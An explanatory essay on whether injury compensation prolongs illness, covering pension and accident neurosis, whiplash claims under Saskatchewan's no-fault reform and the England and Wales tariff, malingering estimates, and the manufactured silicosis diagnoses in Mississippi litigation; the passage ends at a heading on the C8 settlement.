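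Legal recognition now depended on which body heard the case. Germany's highest civil court held that someone who caused an accident could in principle be liable for a pension neurosis (Hübel, 2006, *Vergleichende Darstellung der psychiatrischen und neurologischen Begutachtung*). A man knocked down by a careless driver could therefore sue for a condition that the accident insurer would not pay for. Later courts narrowed this liability, excluding cases where the claimant was using the illness to escape working life or where the reaction was grossly out of proportion to a trivial accident.

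The medical argument also continued after the ruling. In 1929 Viktor von Weizsäcker, a Heidelberg professor, still called pension neurosis a national epidemic. He thought claimants usually cared more about being proved right than about the pension, and proposed the name *Rechtsneurose*, or "legal neurosis". He held that a judge had to apply the law as it stood and could not refuse a pension in order to cure the claimant.

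Veterans lost their recognition in 1934, when the Nazi government revised the pension law to deny any link between war experience and mental illness. Many severely ill veterans ended up in ordinary mental hospitals, where the regime murdered many of them along with other patients.

### "Cured by a verdict"

Foster Kennedy, a New York neurologist, made the doctrine famous in English when he described compensation neurosis in 1946 as a state of mind born of fear, "kept alive by avarice, stimulated by lawyers, and cured by a verdict". *Biopsychosocial interplay of personal injury insurance, legal frameworks, and functional neurological disorder* (Sekine, Oxford and colleagues, 2026) reports that compensation neurosis never became a formal diagnosis in the American psychiatric manual, and that disease classifications from 1979 treated it as a synonym for factitious disorder. The two fit poorly,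 because people with factitious disorder produce symptoms deliberately but without an obvious reward such as money.

The prediction in Kennedy's last phrase fits British and American cases better than German ones, because a lump sum, unlike a pension, ends the claimant's financial interest in being ill. The best-known evidence for it is in *Accident Neurosis*, two lectures that Henry Miller, a neurologist in Newcastle, published in 1961. Miller reviewed 200 consecutive patients with head injuries who had come to him for medico-legal assessment, and judged that 47 had gross neurotic symptoms. These symptoms were more common after slight injuries than after severe ones. He also followed up 50 patients with gross accident neurosis about two years after their claims had ended, and found that only two were still disabled by it.

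That result is only limited evidence that Kennedy was right. Miller chose the 50 because their symptoms seemed to him far out of proportion to their injuries, so they were the claimants most likely to fit his theory. He also had no comparison group of similar patients without a claim, who might have recovered over the same years. And he judged the recoveries himself, after he had already made up his mind about the cause.

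The finding about slight injuries is also weaker evidence than it looks, because medico-legal experts see a skewed sample of patients. Suppose 50 of 1,000 people with slight head injuries develop lasting neurotic symptoms, and 10 of 100 people with severe injuries do. The true rates are 5% and 10%. All the severely injured go to an expert, because their claims are large. Of the slightly injured, the 50 with neurotic symptoms go, along with 50 others whose claims are disputed for some other reason. The expert then sees neurosis in half of the slight cases and a tenth of the severe ones, and wrongly concludes that it is five times as common after slight injuries.

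Later researchers mostly failed to find the recoveries Miller had reported. Tarsh and Royston, in *A follow-up study of accident neurosis* (1985), traced 35 claimants with severe physical symptoms for which doctors had found no organic cause. Few had recovered, and usually not around the time they were paid. The sample was small and also came from medico-legal practice, but these were the patients for whom Kennedy's prediction should have been most accurate.

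In *'Compensation neurosis' revisited* (1995), the Melbourne psychiatrist George Mendelson reported on a larger group of 264 claimants who had not been working when their cases ended. About two years later, 198 of them (75%) were still not working.

Mendelson's 75% is not directly comparable with Miller's 4%, because it covers only people who were still out of work at settlement. Employment is also a poor measure of health. A 55-year-old labourer who has been off work for four years may struggle to find a job however well he feels, and jobs were easier to find in Britain in 1960 than in Australia in the 1980s and early 1990s. The timing of recovery is a better test of Kennedy's theory, which predicts a burst of recoveries soon after payment. Tarsh and Royston looked for this burst and did not find it.

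These studies refute the idea that a verdict usually cures the patient. Seeking compensation may still have done harm, because an illness it prolonged can continue after the money arrives. After years of resting a limb, a patient may have wasted muscles and stiff joints, and the family may have arranged its life around the illness. Sekine and colleagues also cite the view that claimants may be afraid to recover, in case people accuse them of having lied. That fear could keep honest claimants ill, and it would also give anyone faking symptoms a reason to continue.

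### Compensation and the results of surgery

Compensation is associated with worse outcomes even after surgery, where doctors can see what is wrong. *Association Between Compensation Status and Outcome After Surgery* (2005), by the Australian orthopaedic surgeon Ian Harris and colleagues, reviewed 211 studies that compared patients who had compensation, or were seeking it in court, with patients who neither had it nor sought it. The compensated patients did worse in 175 of these studies, no differently in 35, and better in one.

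Harris and colleagues could combine the results of 129 of the studies, with 20,498 patients. The odds of an unsatisfactory outcome were 3.79 times as high for compensated patients as for uncompensated ones (95% confidence interval 3.28 to 4.37). Odds are the number of bad results divided by the number of good ones, so if 20 of every 100 uncompensated patients do badly, their odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 3.79 gives odds of about 0.95 for compensated patients, so about 49 of every 100 do badly.

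This very large difference appeared across countries, operations and types of compensation, but it is only an association. Compensated patients are more likely to have been hurt at work, often in heavy jobs that are hard to return to with a repaired shoulder. Many of the studies relied on patients' own reports of pain or satisfaction, which a pending claim could influence. Surgeons may also operate on weaker grounds when an insurer is paying. Sekine and colleagues warn of this risk for patients with functional symptoms, some of whom have had needless operations, even amputations.

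### How often claimants feign

If greed explained the poor results, many of these patients would have to be exaggerating. Modern estimates of how many do so vary about as widely as the German ones of the 1890s. Mittenberg and colleagues, in *Base Rates of Malingering and Symptom Exaggeration* (2002), surveyed American neuropsychologists about 33,531 cases a year. The respondents judged malingering or exaggeration probable in 29% of personal injury cases and 30% of disability cases, but in only 8% of medical cases with no claim involved.

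These estimates are examiners' opinions, which no one checked against the truth. They also varied with whether claimants' or defendants' lawyers had sent the patients. This could mean that the two sides send different patients, or that examiners are influenced by whoever pays them. The titles of later papers give very different numbers. Larrabee, Millis and Meyers proposed "40 plus or minus 10" per cent in 2009, and Gerald Young proposed 15 plus or minus 15 per cent in 2015, a range that includes zero.

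Much of this evidence comes from tests that look difficult but that most genuine patients pass. In one common design, the examiner shows the patient 50 pictures, then 50 pairs, and asks which picture in each pair the patient has seen before. Someone with no memory of the pictures would get about 25 right by guessing and score 18 or lower only about 3% of the time. A claimant who scores 10 almost certainly knew the right answers and avoided them.

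Few claimants do that badly, so examiners usually fail anyone who scores below a much higher cut-off. Psychologists often set this cut-off so that about 10% of genuine patients also fail. Suppose 150 of 1,000 claimants are feigning and 70% of them, or 105 people, fail the test. Another 85 people fail from among the 850 honest claimants, at the 10% rate. Of the 190 people who fail, about 45% are honest. If nobody were feigning, 100 people would still fail. Researchers can therefore infer little about the rate of feigning from the failure rate unless they know how often the test is wrong. To learn that, they need a group of claimants whose honesty they have established in some other way.

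Feigning clearly happens, and it is probably more common among people with a claim than among other patients. But nobody has measured it well enough to say whether it explains much of the difference Harris and colleagues found.

### The claims process as a cause

Modern research has supported Oppenheim's theory of fear more than his theory of the nerves. Genevieve Grant, Meaghan O'Donnell and colleagues (2014) studied 332 people in three Australian states who had gone to hospital with injuries and claimed compensation. Six years after the injury, about a third recalled high stress from trying to understand what the claim required of them. Thirty percent recalled high stress from delays, and 27% from the number of medical assessments. Claimants who reported high stress were more anxious, depressed and disabled than the others, and had a poorer quality of life.

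The researchers adjusted for signs of vulnerability to stress recorded earlier in the study, because these people might have found anything stressful. The associations became weaker, but most remained. Memory is a harder problem, because the claimants were describing their claims years later, and someone still in pain may remember the insurer's letters with more bitterness than someone who has recovered.

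The American rheumatologist Nortin Hadler wrote in the title of a 1996 paper, "If you have to prove you are ill, you can't get well". Yogarajah and colleagues made the same point about functional symptoms, and Sekine and colleagues add a plausible mechanism, in which recounting a weakness draws attention to it and the attention tends to make it worse. An insurer may also add to the stress by filming the claimant walking normally on a good day and then stopping the payments. On this account, some of the recoveries that once looked suspicious happened because the claims process had ended, much as Oppenheim had argued in 1888.

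About a fifth of patients with functional neurological disorder become involved in a legal or insurance case. The evidence for the mechanism is stronger than the evidence for its effect on recovery. Sekine and colleagues report that research on what predicts recovery has hardly examined social influences such as insurance. They call for studies that compare people who develop the disorder after a compensable injury with people who have the same injury but don't develop it.

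Even so, they suggest that the law should limit what defendants owe for a claimant's existing vulnerability, because open-ended funding may entrench the illness. This is a milder form of the German argument for cutting pensions and carries a similar risk. If the theory is wrong, the limit will leave ill people without treatment, and paid claims will fall just as they would if those people had recovered.

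A simpler explanation is that people who are more badly hurt have more reason to claim. Someone whose ankle heals in six weeks may never call a lawyer, while someone who still limps after two years probably will. A researcher who compares them will find that the claimant did worse, even if neither greed nor the claims process affected the recovery.

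## Whiplash and back pain when the payment rules changed

Studying changes in the law avoids part of this problem, because they alter what everyone can claim, however quickly they heal. Most research on such changes concerns car crashes, particularly whiplash, a neck injury that occurs when a collision, often from behind, throws the head back and forth.

*Incidence of whiplash-associated disorder* (Galasko, Murray and Stephenson, 2002) sets out the grades doctors use. At grade I, the patient reports pain or stiffness and the doctor finds nothing. At grade II, the neck is tender or moves less than it should. Grade III adds signs of nerve trouble, such as weak reflexes, and grade IV means a fracture or dislocation. An X-ray can confirm grade IV, but most patients have a much lower grade. In *Is Chronic Whiplash-Associated Disorder Associated with Central Nervous System Impairments?*, Samusyte,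 Ciceliene and colleagues (2025) studied 45 people hurt in Lithuanian crashes, leaving out anyone with a broken neck, and put 43 of them in grades I and II.

No scan can show whether these patients' pain is real or how long it will last. Routine scans usually look normal, and any findings do not clearly predict who will recover. In the Lithuanian study, how far patients could move their necks, measured by tape, did not match how stiff they said they felt. About a fifth of people have neck pain, so some drivers would have had a sore neck that month even without the crash.

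Recorded whiplash rose steeply in the 1980s and 1990s. At Hope Hospital in Salford, Galasko and colleagues counted 72 cases among 929 emergency patients from road accidents in the year before front seat belts became compulsory in 1983. The next year there were 193 among 940, and by 1995, 57% of such patients had whiplash. Belts may explain some of the first jump, but not the sevenfold growth in cases after it. The researchers suggested that heavier traffic with more low-speed collisions, stiffer cars, cultural attitudes and more litigation had contributed.

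The compensation system could affect even the hospital count. As the researchers pointed out, a claim could depend on whether the driver had reported symptoms at the start, so anyone thinking of suing had a reason to go to hospital. All these influences changed together over fifteen years and no one could separate them, whereas in Saskatchewan the payment rule changed overnight.

### Saskatchewan stops paying for pain and suffering

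On 1 January 1995 this Canadian province replaced its tort system for traffic injuries with a no-fault system that did not pay for pain and suffering. Cassidy, Carroll and colleagues (2000), in *Effect of eliminating compensation for pain and suffering on the outcome*, studied people who filed injury claims between July 1994 and December 1995. Of 9,006 potentially eligible claimants, 7,462 met the study's criteria for whiplash.

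Whiplash claims fell by about 28% when the tort system ended, from 417 per 100,000 people in its last six months to 302 and 296 in the next two six-month periods. The 417 and the 296 cover the same months of the year, so the season does not explain the fall. The median time from injury until the claim closed fell from 433 days to 194 in the first period after the change and was 203 in the second. Men's claims dropped by 43% and women's by only 15%. The new rule was the same for both, so the loss of the payment cannot by itself explain why men's claims fell so much more.

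Back pain claims followed the same pattern. Cassidy, Carroll and colleagues (2003), in *Low back pain after traffic collisions*, counted 4,473 claims over the same eighteen months. The claim rate fell from 256 to 176 per 100,000 in six months, and the median time to closure dropped from 505 days to 210. The neck and back results are not independent, because one crash can cause both injuries. But the fall in back claims does rule out the possibility that drivers responded to the new law by calling their neck injuries back injuries, since back claims would then have risen.

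The researchers concluded that ending the payments was associated with fewer whiplash injuries and a better prognosis. Arthur Croft and Michael Freeman disputed both conclusions in a commentary published by MPA Media. They noted that Saskatchewan Government Insurance, the public insurer that paid the claims, had funded the research. This was a fair point, although Croft and Freeman are chiropractors, and claims took longer to close when the claimant saw a chiropractor.

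Croft and Freeman's main objection was that closing a claim does not show that the claimant has recovered. The researchers had sent claimants questionnaires for a year after the injury, but Croft and Freeman said the paper did not report whether claimants were any better off under the new system. Earlier studies had shown that many people stay ill after their claims settle. Claims could also close sooner because the new system removed payments for pain and suffering, which left less to negotiate. Under the tort system, the two sides had to agree on the amount, and a careful lawyer would wait to see how the neck healed before proposing one.

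Croft and Freeman also objected that more than the payment had changed. Claimants who needed care for more than six weeks now had to attend rehabilitation and counselling programmes, which they wrote were staffed by the insurer's own employees. Some patients may have given up their claims to avoid the programmes, while others may have recovered faster because they got treatment early. Either effect would shorten claims for reasons largely unrelated to payment for pain.

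Another of their arguments mistakenly compares the figure of 417, which covers six months, with an earlier estimate of 700 per 100,000, which covers a year. They used this comparison to suggest that claims might already have been falling before the reform.

Some of the Saskatchewan researchers answered the main objection in *Association between neck pain intensity, physical functioning, depressive symptomatology and time-to-claim-closure*, which used surveys of 5,398 of the claimants. People in better health closed their claims sooner under both the tort and no-fault systems. A 10-point increase in pain lowered the rate at which claims closed by 13–24% under tort and by 18% under no-fault. Depressive symptoms lowered it by 37% under tort and 36% under no-fault.

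That is good evidence that closure is related to health, but it does not show that the reform made anyone healthier, so the faster recovery remains unproven. If a hospital that sends its fittest patients home first halves the length of every stay, the fittest will still leave first, but no patient will be fitter as a result. The fall in the number of claims is better supported, though the evidence for it comes from a single half-year of tort claims in one province.

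Return to work would be a better measure than claim closure. Researchers chose it for their planned evaluation of British Columbia's move from fault-based to no-fault car insurance in May 2021. The pandemic complicates their comparison because it changed both driving and work in the middle of the period.

### Places where drivers expected less

Quebec already had a no-fault system in 1987, when its insurer paid about 70 whiplash claims per 100,000 people. Estimates for Saskatchewan under the tort system ran as high as 700. This tenfold gap looks like a much larger effect of the payment rules than the 1995 fall in claims.

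Most of the gap between Saskatchewan's and Quebec's whiplash claim rates must have a cause other than no-fault insurance. After Saskatchewan switched to no-fault, its two half-yearly figures still added up to 598 claims per 100,000 in a year, more than eight times Quebec's rate. The provinces may have counted different things. Quebec's figure covers only claims that the insurer paid, and over 70% of the money replaced lost earnings, so the figure may have left out drivers who went to work with a sore neck.

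*Managing moral hazard in motor vehicle accident insurance claims* (2013) compared a wider range of systems. Moral hazard is the economists' term for the way people change their behaviour when insurance bears the cost. In Canada, people recovered faster and made fewer claims under no-fault than under tort, provided that the no-fault system barred lawsuits or allowed them only above a high cost threshold. In the United States, no-fault systems with low thresholds did worse than tort. A low threshold might let a driver sue for pain and suffering once her medical bills pass $2,000, which gives her a good reason to book more physiotherapy if they stand at $1,700. Whether a system is called no-fault therefore predicts outcomes less well than its rules on what triggers a payment.

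In Lithuania in the 1990s, drivers had little prospect of compensation, and most had never heard that a whiplash injury could become chronic. Harald Schrader and colleagues (1996), in *Natural evolution of late whiplash syndrome outside the medicolegal context*, used police records to find 202 people in cars that had been hit from behind one to three years earlier. They compared them with 202 other residents of the same age and sex. Seventeen of the crash victims (8.4%) and fourteen of the others (6.9%) had neck pain on more than seven days a month. The researchers suggested that chronic whiplash elsewhere came largely from expecting to be disabled and from blaming the crash for pain that people already had.

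Freeman and other critics replied that the study was too small to support this. Only 31 of the 202 remembered having neck pain soon after the crash. If the crash left one in five of those 31 with lasting pain, that would add six cases, or three percentage points, to the crash group. With about 200 people in each group, chance alone commonly shifts the difference between them by two or three points, so the study would miss a real effect of three points about four times in five.

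In 1999, Obelieniene and colleagues published a second Lithuanian study that largely met that criticism. They followed 210 crash victims and 210 controls for a year, starting soon after the accident. About 60 of the victims had neck pain at first, and it lasted no longer than 17 days in any of them. If a third of those 60 had developed chronic pain, as studies in other countries would suggest, the researchers would have found about 20 cases.

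Samusyte and colleagues found something different in 45 patients who had come to a hospital in Kaunas between 2008 and 2010, when car insurance had become compulsory but covered only severe whiplash injuries. About eight months later, 32 of them (71%) still had at least one symptom, and 16 (36%) still had neck pain, close to the 38% that a review of studies had found at one year. The researchers criticised the earlier Lithuanian work for relying on postal questionnaires about a narrow range of symptoms.

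Both results can be right. The earlier researchers started with people in crashes, most of whom had little wrong with them, whereas Samusyte and colleagues started with people who had gone to hospital. Only 71 of the 219 people they invited enrolled, and those in the most pain may have been the most willing. The 50 controls, many of them hospital staff and students, also had aches. By the end, neck pain was about as common and as strong among the controls as among the patients, because some controls had developed it and some patients no longer had it.

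None of the 45 was still on sick leave. Elsewhere, up to about a fifth of people report a reduced capacity for work after whiplash. In a sample this small, finding no one on sick leave would be unsurprising if the true rate were 5%, but very unlikely if it were 20%. So whiplash can hurt for months in people with almost no hope of payment, though they seem to keep working.

This may not mean they were less disabled. *Whiplash Syndrome Reloaded*, a study of internet searches, quotes Obelieniene and colleagues' remark that Lithuanian victims saw whiplash as "a benign injury not requiring any medical attention". That belief might protect people from the nocebo effect, but it would also keep a badly hurt driver from seeing a doctor. Someone who cannot claim compensation may also go back to work only because they have rent to pay.

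### The tariff in England and Wales

England and Wales kept the right to sue for whiplash but reduced the damages. Since 31 May 2021 a fixed tariff has set damages for the pain of a whiplash injury lasting up to two years. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Post-implementation review of the Whiplash Reform Programme* (2025), the first tariff ran from £240, for up to three months of symptoms, to £4,345 for the longest cases with minor psychological injury. For an injury expected to last nine months, damages fell from an average of about £2,600 to £840. The government raised the tariff by about 15% in 2025 to allow for inflation.

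Two other rules changed on the same day. Insurers could no longer offer to settle a claim without medical evidence. The government also moved most road injury claims worth up to £5,000 into the small claims system, where claimants who win usually cannot recover their lawyers' fees. Any fall in claims could therefore come from the lower payments, the need for medical evidence or fewer claimants using lawyers.

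Legal Futures' *Motor injury claims and OIC activity fall to new low* reports that a government unit registered 282,428 motor injury claims in 2025, down 57% from 653,983 in 2019. The director of an association of firms that support claimants said the roads had not become notably safer, but claiming had become far harder.

In the same data, claims by injured workers against their employers, to which the tariff does not apply, fell by 49%, from 86,996 to 44,129. Claims against businesses and public bodies fell by 23%. Something besides the whiplash reform was reducing injury claims, perhaps the pandemic and the move to working from home, so the reform alone may have reduced claims by much less than 57%.

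The injuries people claimed for also changed. The government's online portal for these cases, Official Injury Claim, opened when the tariff took effect. About four years later, Insurance Times' *OIC portal savings 'at risk' as non-tariff personal injury claims surge past 50%* reported that more than half of claims included injuries outside the tariff. Official Injury Claim's *Claims data* (2026) shows that people filed 56,812 claims between April and June 2026. Only 26.5% were for injuries that the tariff covered completely, while 69.5% combined whiplash with something else, such as a bruised knee, a cut or headaches.

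Claimants have a clear incentive to list injuries beyond whiplash. In settled claims the tariff part has averaged about £750, and the part for other injuries, where there was one, about £1,075. Before 2021 a solicitor had less reason to list a bruised knee separately, because a judge or insurer could cover it and the neck injury in a single sum. Many of the added injuries are probably real ones that nobody used to write down. Others may be relabelled, such as a headache that once counted as part of the whiplash and is now listed separately. Some may be invented, since a bruise can fade before any doctor sees it. The portal's figures cannot separate these cases, because they record what people claimed, not what a doctor would have found on the day of the crash.

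Psychological injuries are also near the boundary of the tariff, which covers minor ones but not serious ones. A doctor's description of an injury as minor can therefore decide whether the tariff applies. Verisk, a company whose software insurers use to value claims, reports that settlements with some psychological injury in the medical report rose by 19.1% between late 2021 and late 2025. It names the tariff and greater awareness of mental health as possible causes. The minutes of the Ministry of Justice's *Official Injury Claim (OIC) Advisory Group meeting* (2026) record a concern that some experts might not feel confident enough to call a psychological injury only minor.

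The courts had to work out how to combine the whiplash tariff with damages for other injuries. In *Hassam and another v Rabot and another* (2024), the UK Supreme Court considered the claims of two men hurt in separate crashes, each with whiplash and other injuries. The defendants argued that the tariff already covered any pain caused by both kinds of injury, so the men could recover extra only for suffering caused by the other injuries alone. The claimants wanted the two sums added together.

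The judges rejected both positions. A court must add the two amounts, then reduce the non-tariff part to avoid compensating the same pain twice, but the total must not fall below what the claimant would have received for the other injuries alone. Mr Rabot's £1,390 and £2,500 came to £3,890, which the trial judge reduced to £3,100. Mr Briggs had £840 for whiplash and £3,000 for the rest. The trial judge had awarded him £2,800, less than his other injuries were worth alone, and the Court of Appeal had raised this to £3,500. The Supreme Court rejected the defendants' approach partly because claimants could not realistically say which pain came from which injury. The ruling was fair to people who really had more than one injury, but it preserved the incentive for claimants to look for a second one.

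The whiplash tariff did not produce the expected shift towards longer predicted recovery times. Payments rise with the predicted recovery time in three-month steps, so a claimant whose neck should heal in five and a half months gains by persuading the doctor to predict seven. The government's review compared medical reports from 2019/20 and 2023/24 and found little change in how the injuries were spread across the steps, as Legal Futures reported in *Whiplash tariff set to rise 15% as Mahmood finally publishes review*.

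If the prospect of compensation prolongs neck pain, cutting payments by two-thirds should have shortened the injuries. The medical reports do not show this, but they contain doctors' forecasts rather than measured recoveries. If people with mild injuries also stopped claiming, the remaining claimants would have had longer injuries on average, which could hide a real improvement.

### Lawyers and slow recoveries

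In June 2026, claims on the portal took an average of 386 days to settle when the claimant had a lawyer or other representative and 173 days when the claimant did not. The tariff depends mainly on how long the injury lasts, and the average tariff payment was almost identical for the two groups, at £748 with representation and £750 without. People with similar injuries were waiting more than twice as long if they had representation. Croft and Freeman's warning about Saskatchewan, that the length of a claim is a poor guide to the length of an injury, applies here as well.

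Many researchers have compared people's health itself, and often find that those with lawyers recover more slowly. But slow recovery is also a reason to hire a lawyer, so the supposed effect may really be the cause, which statisticians call reverse causality.

In a hypothetical example, 100 drivers have equally sore necks on the day they crash. Eighty recover in two months. The other twenty have worse injuries, which nobody can detect yet, and take twelve months. Eight of the drivers who recover quickly hire a lawyer straight away. By the fourth month, fifteen of the slower group, still in pain and worried about their jobs, have also hired one. In this example, hiring a lawyer has no effect on recovery.

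With a lawyer: (15 × 12 + 8 × 2) ÷ 23 = 8.5 months on average

Without a lawyer: (5 × 12 + 72 × 2) ÷ 77 = 2.6 months on average

Lawyers have not delayed anyone's recovery, but they appear to delay it by almost six months. A careful researcher would normally adjust for how much pain the drivers reported at the start, but that would not help here because they all reported the same amount.

Spearing and Connelly (2011), in *Whiplash and the compensation hypothesis*, argued that problems of this kind undermined the evidence that compensation harms health. The following year Spearing, Connelly and colleagues (2012), in *Does injury compensation lead to worse health after whiplash?*, reviewed eleven studies that followed people over time. They left out studies that covered only claimants or used a proxy for health, which excluded studies like the Saskatchewan one. Nine of the sixteen results linked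 some aspect of compensation, such as hiring a lawyer or filing a claim, with significantly worse health. The studies behind those nine were no better or worse than the rest, and none dealt with reverse causality. The reviewers concluded that the studies gave "no clear evidence" that compensation leads to worse health, but they did not conclude that compensation is harmless.

In *Research on injury compensation and health outcomes* (2012), Spearing, Connelly and colleagues reanalysed data on English drivers with neck pain after rear-end collisions. In an ordinary comparison, claimants recovered worse than people who did not claim. When the researchers allowed for the possibility that poor recovery leads people to claim, the result reversed and claiming seemed to help, perhaps by paying for treatment or easing money worries.

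This result calls for some caution because statistical methods for inferring cause depend on assumptions that the data cannot fully test, and the paper was mainly a teaching example. A review by Murgatroyd, Casey and colleagues (2015), *The Effect of Financial Compensation on Health Outcomes following Musculoskeletal Injury*, found no study that linked compensation with better health. But studies with the same flaw will tend to agree with one another. The reanalysis is enough to show that the ordinary comparison is not a reliable guide even to the direction of the effect.

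### Injuries that are hard to verify

When a legislature raises benefits for everyone, reverse causality cannot explain a change in time off work, because one worker's slow recovery does not change the law. In *Workers' Compensation and Moral Hazard* (1991), the economists Georges Dionne and Pierre St-Michel compared how long injured workers in Quebec stayed off work before and after the province made their benefits more generous in 1979. They also separated injuries that a doctor can easily verify, such as a fracture, from those where the doctor depends heavily on what the patient says, such as low back pain.

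Absences grew longer after the increase, especially for injuries that were hard to verify. The study is persuasive because it compares these with injuries that were easier to verify. Suppose, with invented figures, that absences for fractures rose from 60 days to 62 and absences for back pain from 30 to 36. A recession, or a new habit among employers of keeping injured workers at home, might have added two days to both, but would be less likely to add another four for back pain alone. The comparison would still mislead if something else in those years had lengthened absences for back pain but not for fractures, such as a new medical fashion for bed rest.

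The finding fits whiplash, since a sore neck is about as hard to verify as a sore back. Both cheating and honest behaviour would produce this pattern. A cheat can fake back pain but not a fracture on an X-ray. An honest roofer with a broken wrist has to stay at home until the bone heals, whatever the benefit, but with a bad back he can often work in pain, and on a low benefit he may have to. If the benefit rises, he can afford to stay at home until his back stops hurting. His absence gets longer, though his back is no worse and he hasn't lied about it. Dionne and St-Michel measured days off work, which cannot distinguish him from a colleague who stayed at home without pain.

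## Silica screening and the C8 study in American mass litigation

Many diseases appear as small shadows on a chest X-ray, so a doctor has to judge which of them the patient has. In the early 2000s, American law firms paid for thousands of these judgements about workers who might have breathed silica dust.

Silica is the main ingredient of sand. Workers who inhale fine silica dust, for example while sandblasting, can develop silicosis, an incurable and sometimes fatal scarring of the lungs. American deaths from silicosis fell from 1,157 in 1968 to 187 in 1999, and Mississippi had one of the lowest rates. Judge Janis Jack (2005), in *In Re Silica Products Liability Litigation*, estimated from such figures that Mississippi should see about eight new cases a year.

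The number of people filing silicosis claims in Mississippi's courts rose from about 76 in 2001 to about 10,642 in 2002. The total for 2002 to 2004 was 20,479, more than five times the number of new cases Judge Jack would have expected in the whole country.

Death records miss some silicosis, so better detection could explain part of a rise like this. But nobody outside the courts had noticed an outbreak. Mississippi's health department and medical association knew of no increase, although ten cases in one Texas county had prompted a federal alert in 1988. None of the doctors diagnosing thousands of new cases had telephoned an employer, a union or a health agency.

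### How the screening companies worked

More than 10,000 of the claimants came before Jack, because federal courts can send similar lawsuits to a single judge for the stages before trial. N&M, a small Mississippi company whose two owners had no medical training, had generated about 6,757 of the claims. It first screened people for asbestos claims, and around 2001 law firms began asking it to look for silicosis. The firms supplied lists of their asbestos clients and advertised for new clients. Receptionists asked callers whether they had worked with silica, and the law firms decided how much exposure was enough. Callers who qualified had a chest X-ray in a van parked outside a hotel, a restaurant or a K-Mart.

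One law firm, Campbell Cherry, paid N&M $750 for each person who was diagnosed with silicosis and signed up as a client, and nothing for anyone else N&M screened. "You had to do large numbers," N&M's co-owner Heath Mason testified. Jack calculated that Campbell Cherry had probably paid about $3.2 million on these terms.

N&M sent the X-rays to B readers, doctors with a federal certificate in classifying X-rays for dust disease. When a second reader disagreed with a positive reading, N&M sent the X-ray to a third, and perhaps to a fourth. Some law firms accepted the first positive reading even after two other readers had found no silicosis. Attfield and Petsonk (2004) of the federal occupational health institute pointed out that the government's screening programme, by contrast, requires at least two readers to agree.

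Suppose each reader independently sees disease in 10% of healthy lungs. If two readers must agree, 1% of healthy people (0.1 × 0.1) receive a diagnosis. If one positive reading out of three is enough, the share rises to about 27% (1 − 0.9³). N&M's readers weren't fully independent, because the first reader's result was written on the X-ray's jacket. One of the later readers admitted that it had probably influenced him.

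### How the court found out

Jack had ordered every claimant to fill in a fact sheet naming their doctors. By early 2005, 9,083 claimants had listed about 8,000 doctors who had treated them, but all the silicosis diagnoses came from 12 doctors, hardly any of whom had treated the people they diagnosed.

In October 2004 the defendants' lawyers questioned one of the twelve, George Martindale, under oath. Martindale, a radiologist in Alabama, had his name on 3,617 diagnoses, which he had produced on 48 days for $35 each. He said he had only read X-rays. He had not spoken to any claimant and did not know the criteria for diagnosing silicosis. He had assumed that another doctor was making the diagnosis and that his own reading was a second check.

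Jack then called the other diagnosing doctors and the screening companies to three days of hearings in February 2005. Ray Harron had read X-rays for about 6,350 of the claimants. He testified that typists turned his tick-box forms into written diagnoses and stamped his name on them, and that he did not read the results. The typists had used one form to produce two reports on the same man, one diagnosing asbestosis and the other silicosis. Harron called his conclusion "a legal standard and not a real diagnosis".

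At least 4,031 of N&M's silicosis claimants had also claimed from a trust for people with asbestos disease. A person can have both diseases, but several specialists said they had never seen a patient who did. On an X-ray, silicosis usually appears as small round marks in the upper lungs, whereas asbestosis appears as irregular marks lower down.

Harron had read X-rays of 1,807 of these people twice, first for asbestos claims and later for silica claims. He found only the irregular marks of asbestosis in 99% of them the first time, and signs of silicosis in all of them the second time. Some could have developed silicosis in between, but asbestos scars are permanent, and in several people the marks Harron had seen earlier were missing from his later reading. He attributed this to normal variation between readings, but Jack concluded that he had found "the disease he was currently being paid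 to find". When the defendants' lawyers were about to present eight more examples, Harron asked for a lawyer of his own, and he did not return to the witness stand.

This was relabelling, but it was done by doctors and typists to X-rays rather than by patients to their own complaints. It did not require many claimants to fake illness. Some gave work histories that contradicted their earlier asbestos claims, but many had simply answered an advertisement, had an X-ray and learned from a lawyer, often by post, that they had an incurable disease. Some of them presumably believed it and told their families.

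Jack ruled on 30 June 2005 that the federal courts had no jurisdiction over most of the litigation, and she sent 90 of the 111 cases back to the state courts. She could formally exclude the doctors' evidence in only one case, which had 100 claimants. She ordered the law firm in that case to pay 1% of the cost of the hearings, or about $8,250 by her estimate. Engage, a legal journal, later reported that she had declared the diagnoses behind all but one of 10,000 cases unreliable. This is close to her opinion that the diagnoses "were manufactured for money", but she did not have the power to decide that for most of the cases.

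Some claimants with worthless diagnoses may really have been ill. More than a million American workers were still breathing silica, and one claimant, Clark Kirkland, was about to have a lung transplant. His lawyer had tried to drop his claim against the mask manufacturer 3M without his consent. Judge Jack first suggested using neutral doctors in October 2004, but the claimants' lawyers refused. In February 2005 they promised to set up a medical panel themselves, but four months later they had not told her of any steps towards one. The litigation before her therefore never established how many of the 10,000 claimants had silicosis.

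### The asbestos X-rays

A year before the ruling, Joseph Gitlin and colleagues at Johns Hopkins had tested B readers' work in asbestos cases. They gave six independent readers 492 X-rays that claimants' lawyers had used in lawsuits. According to PropertyCasualty360's *Asbestos Expert Testimony Doubted* (2004), the original readers had found possible asbestos damage in 95.9% of cases, and the independent readers in 4.5%. Gitlin and colleagues considered the gap too large to be explained by ordinary disagreement between readers.

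An asbestos-defence lawyer had helped to start the study, according to AuntMinnie's *The back story on asbestos x-ray B readers*, so it too began with someone who had an interest in the answer. A bigger problem is that lawyers had used each film on the basis of the first reader's conclusion, as Gitlin and colleagues explain in AuntMinnie's *Study sounds alarm over integrity of expert readers' testimony*. Films with negative readings would mostly have dropped out before the study began.

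That selection could produce a gap of this size without any dishonesty. Suppose a law firm screens 10,000 people with healthy lungs, and a reader mistakenly finds damage in 5% of them. The firm files only the 500 positive films. The first reader called all of these abnormal, but a new reader who makes mistakes at random and at the same rate would call only about 5% of them abnormal. This could be the whole explanation only if the firm screened twenty people for every claim it filed.

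A firm could save money by hiring readers who saw disease more often. The 33 B readers who worked for a US Navy asbestos programme varied widely, reporting signs of dust disease in as few as under 2% and as many as 32% of X-rays. Gitlin's comparison shows that a positive reading in a lawsuit was very weak evidence of disease, though it cannot show how many of the original readers were dishonest.

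### The C8 settlement

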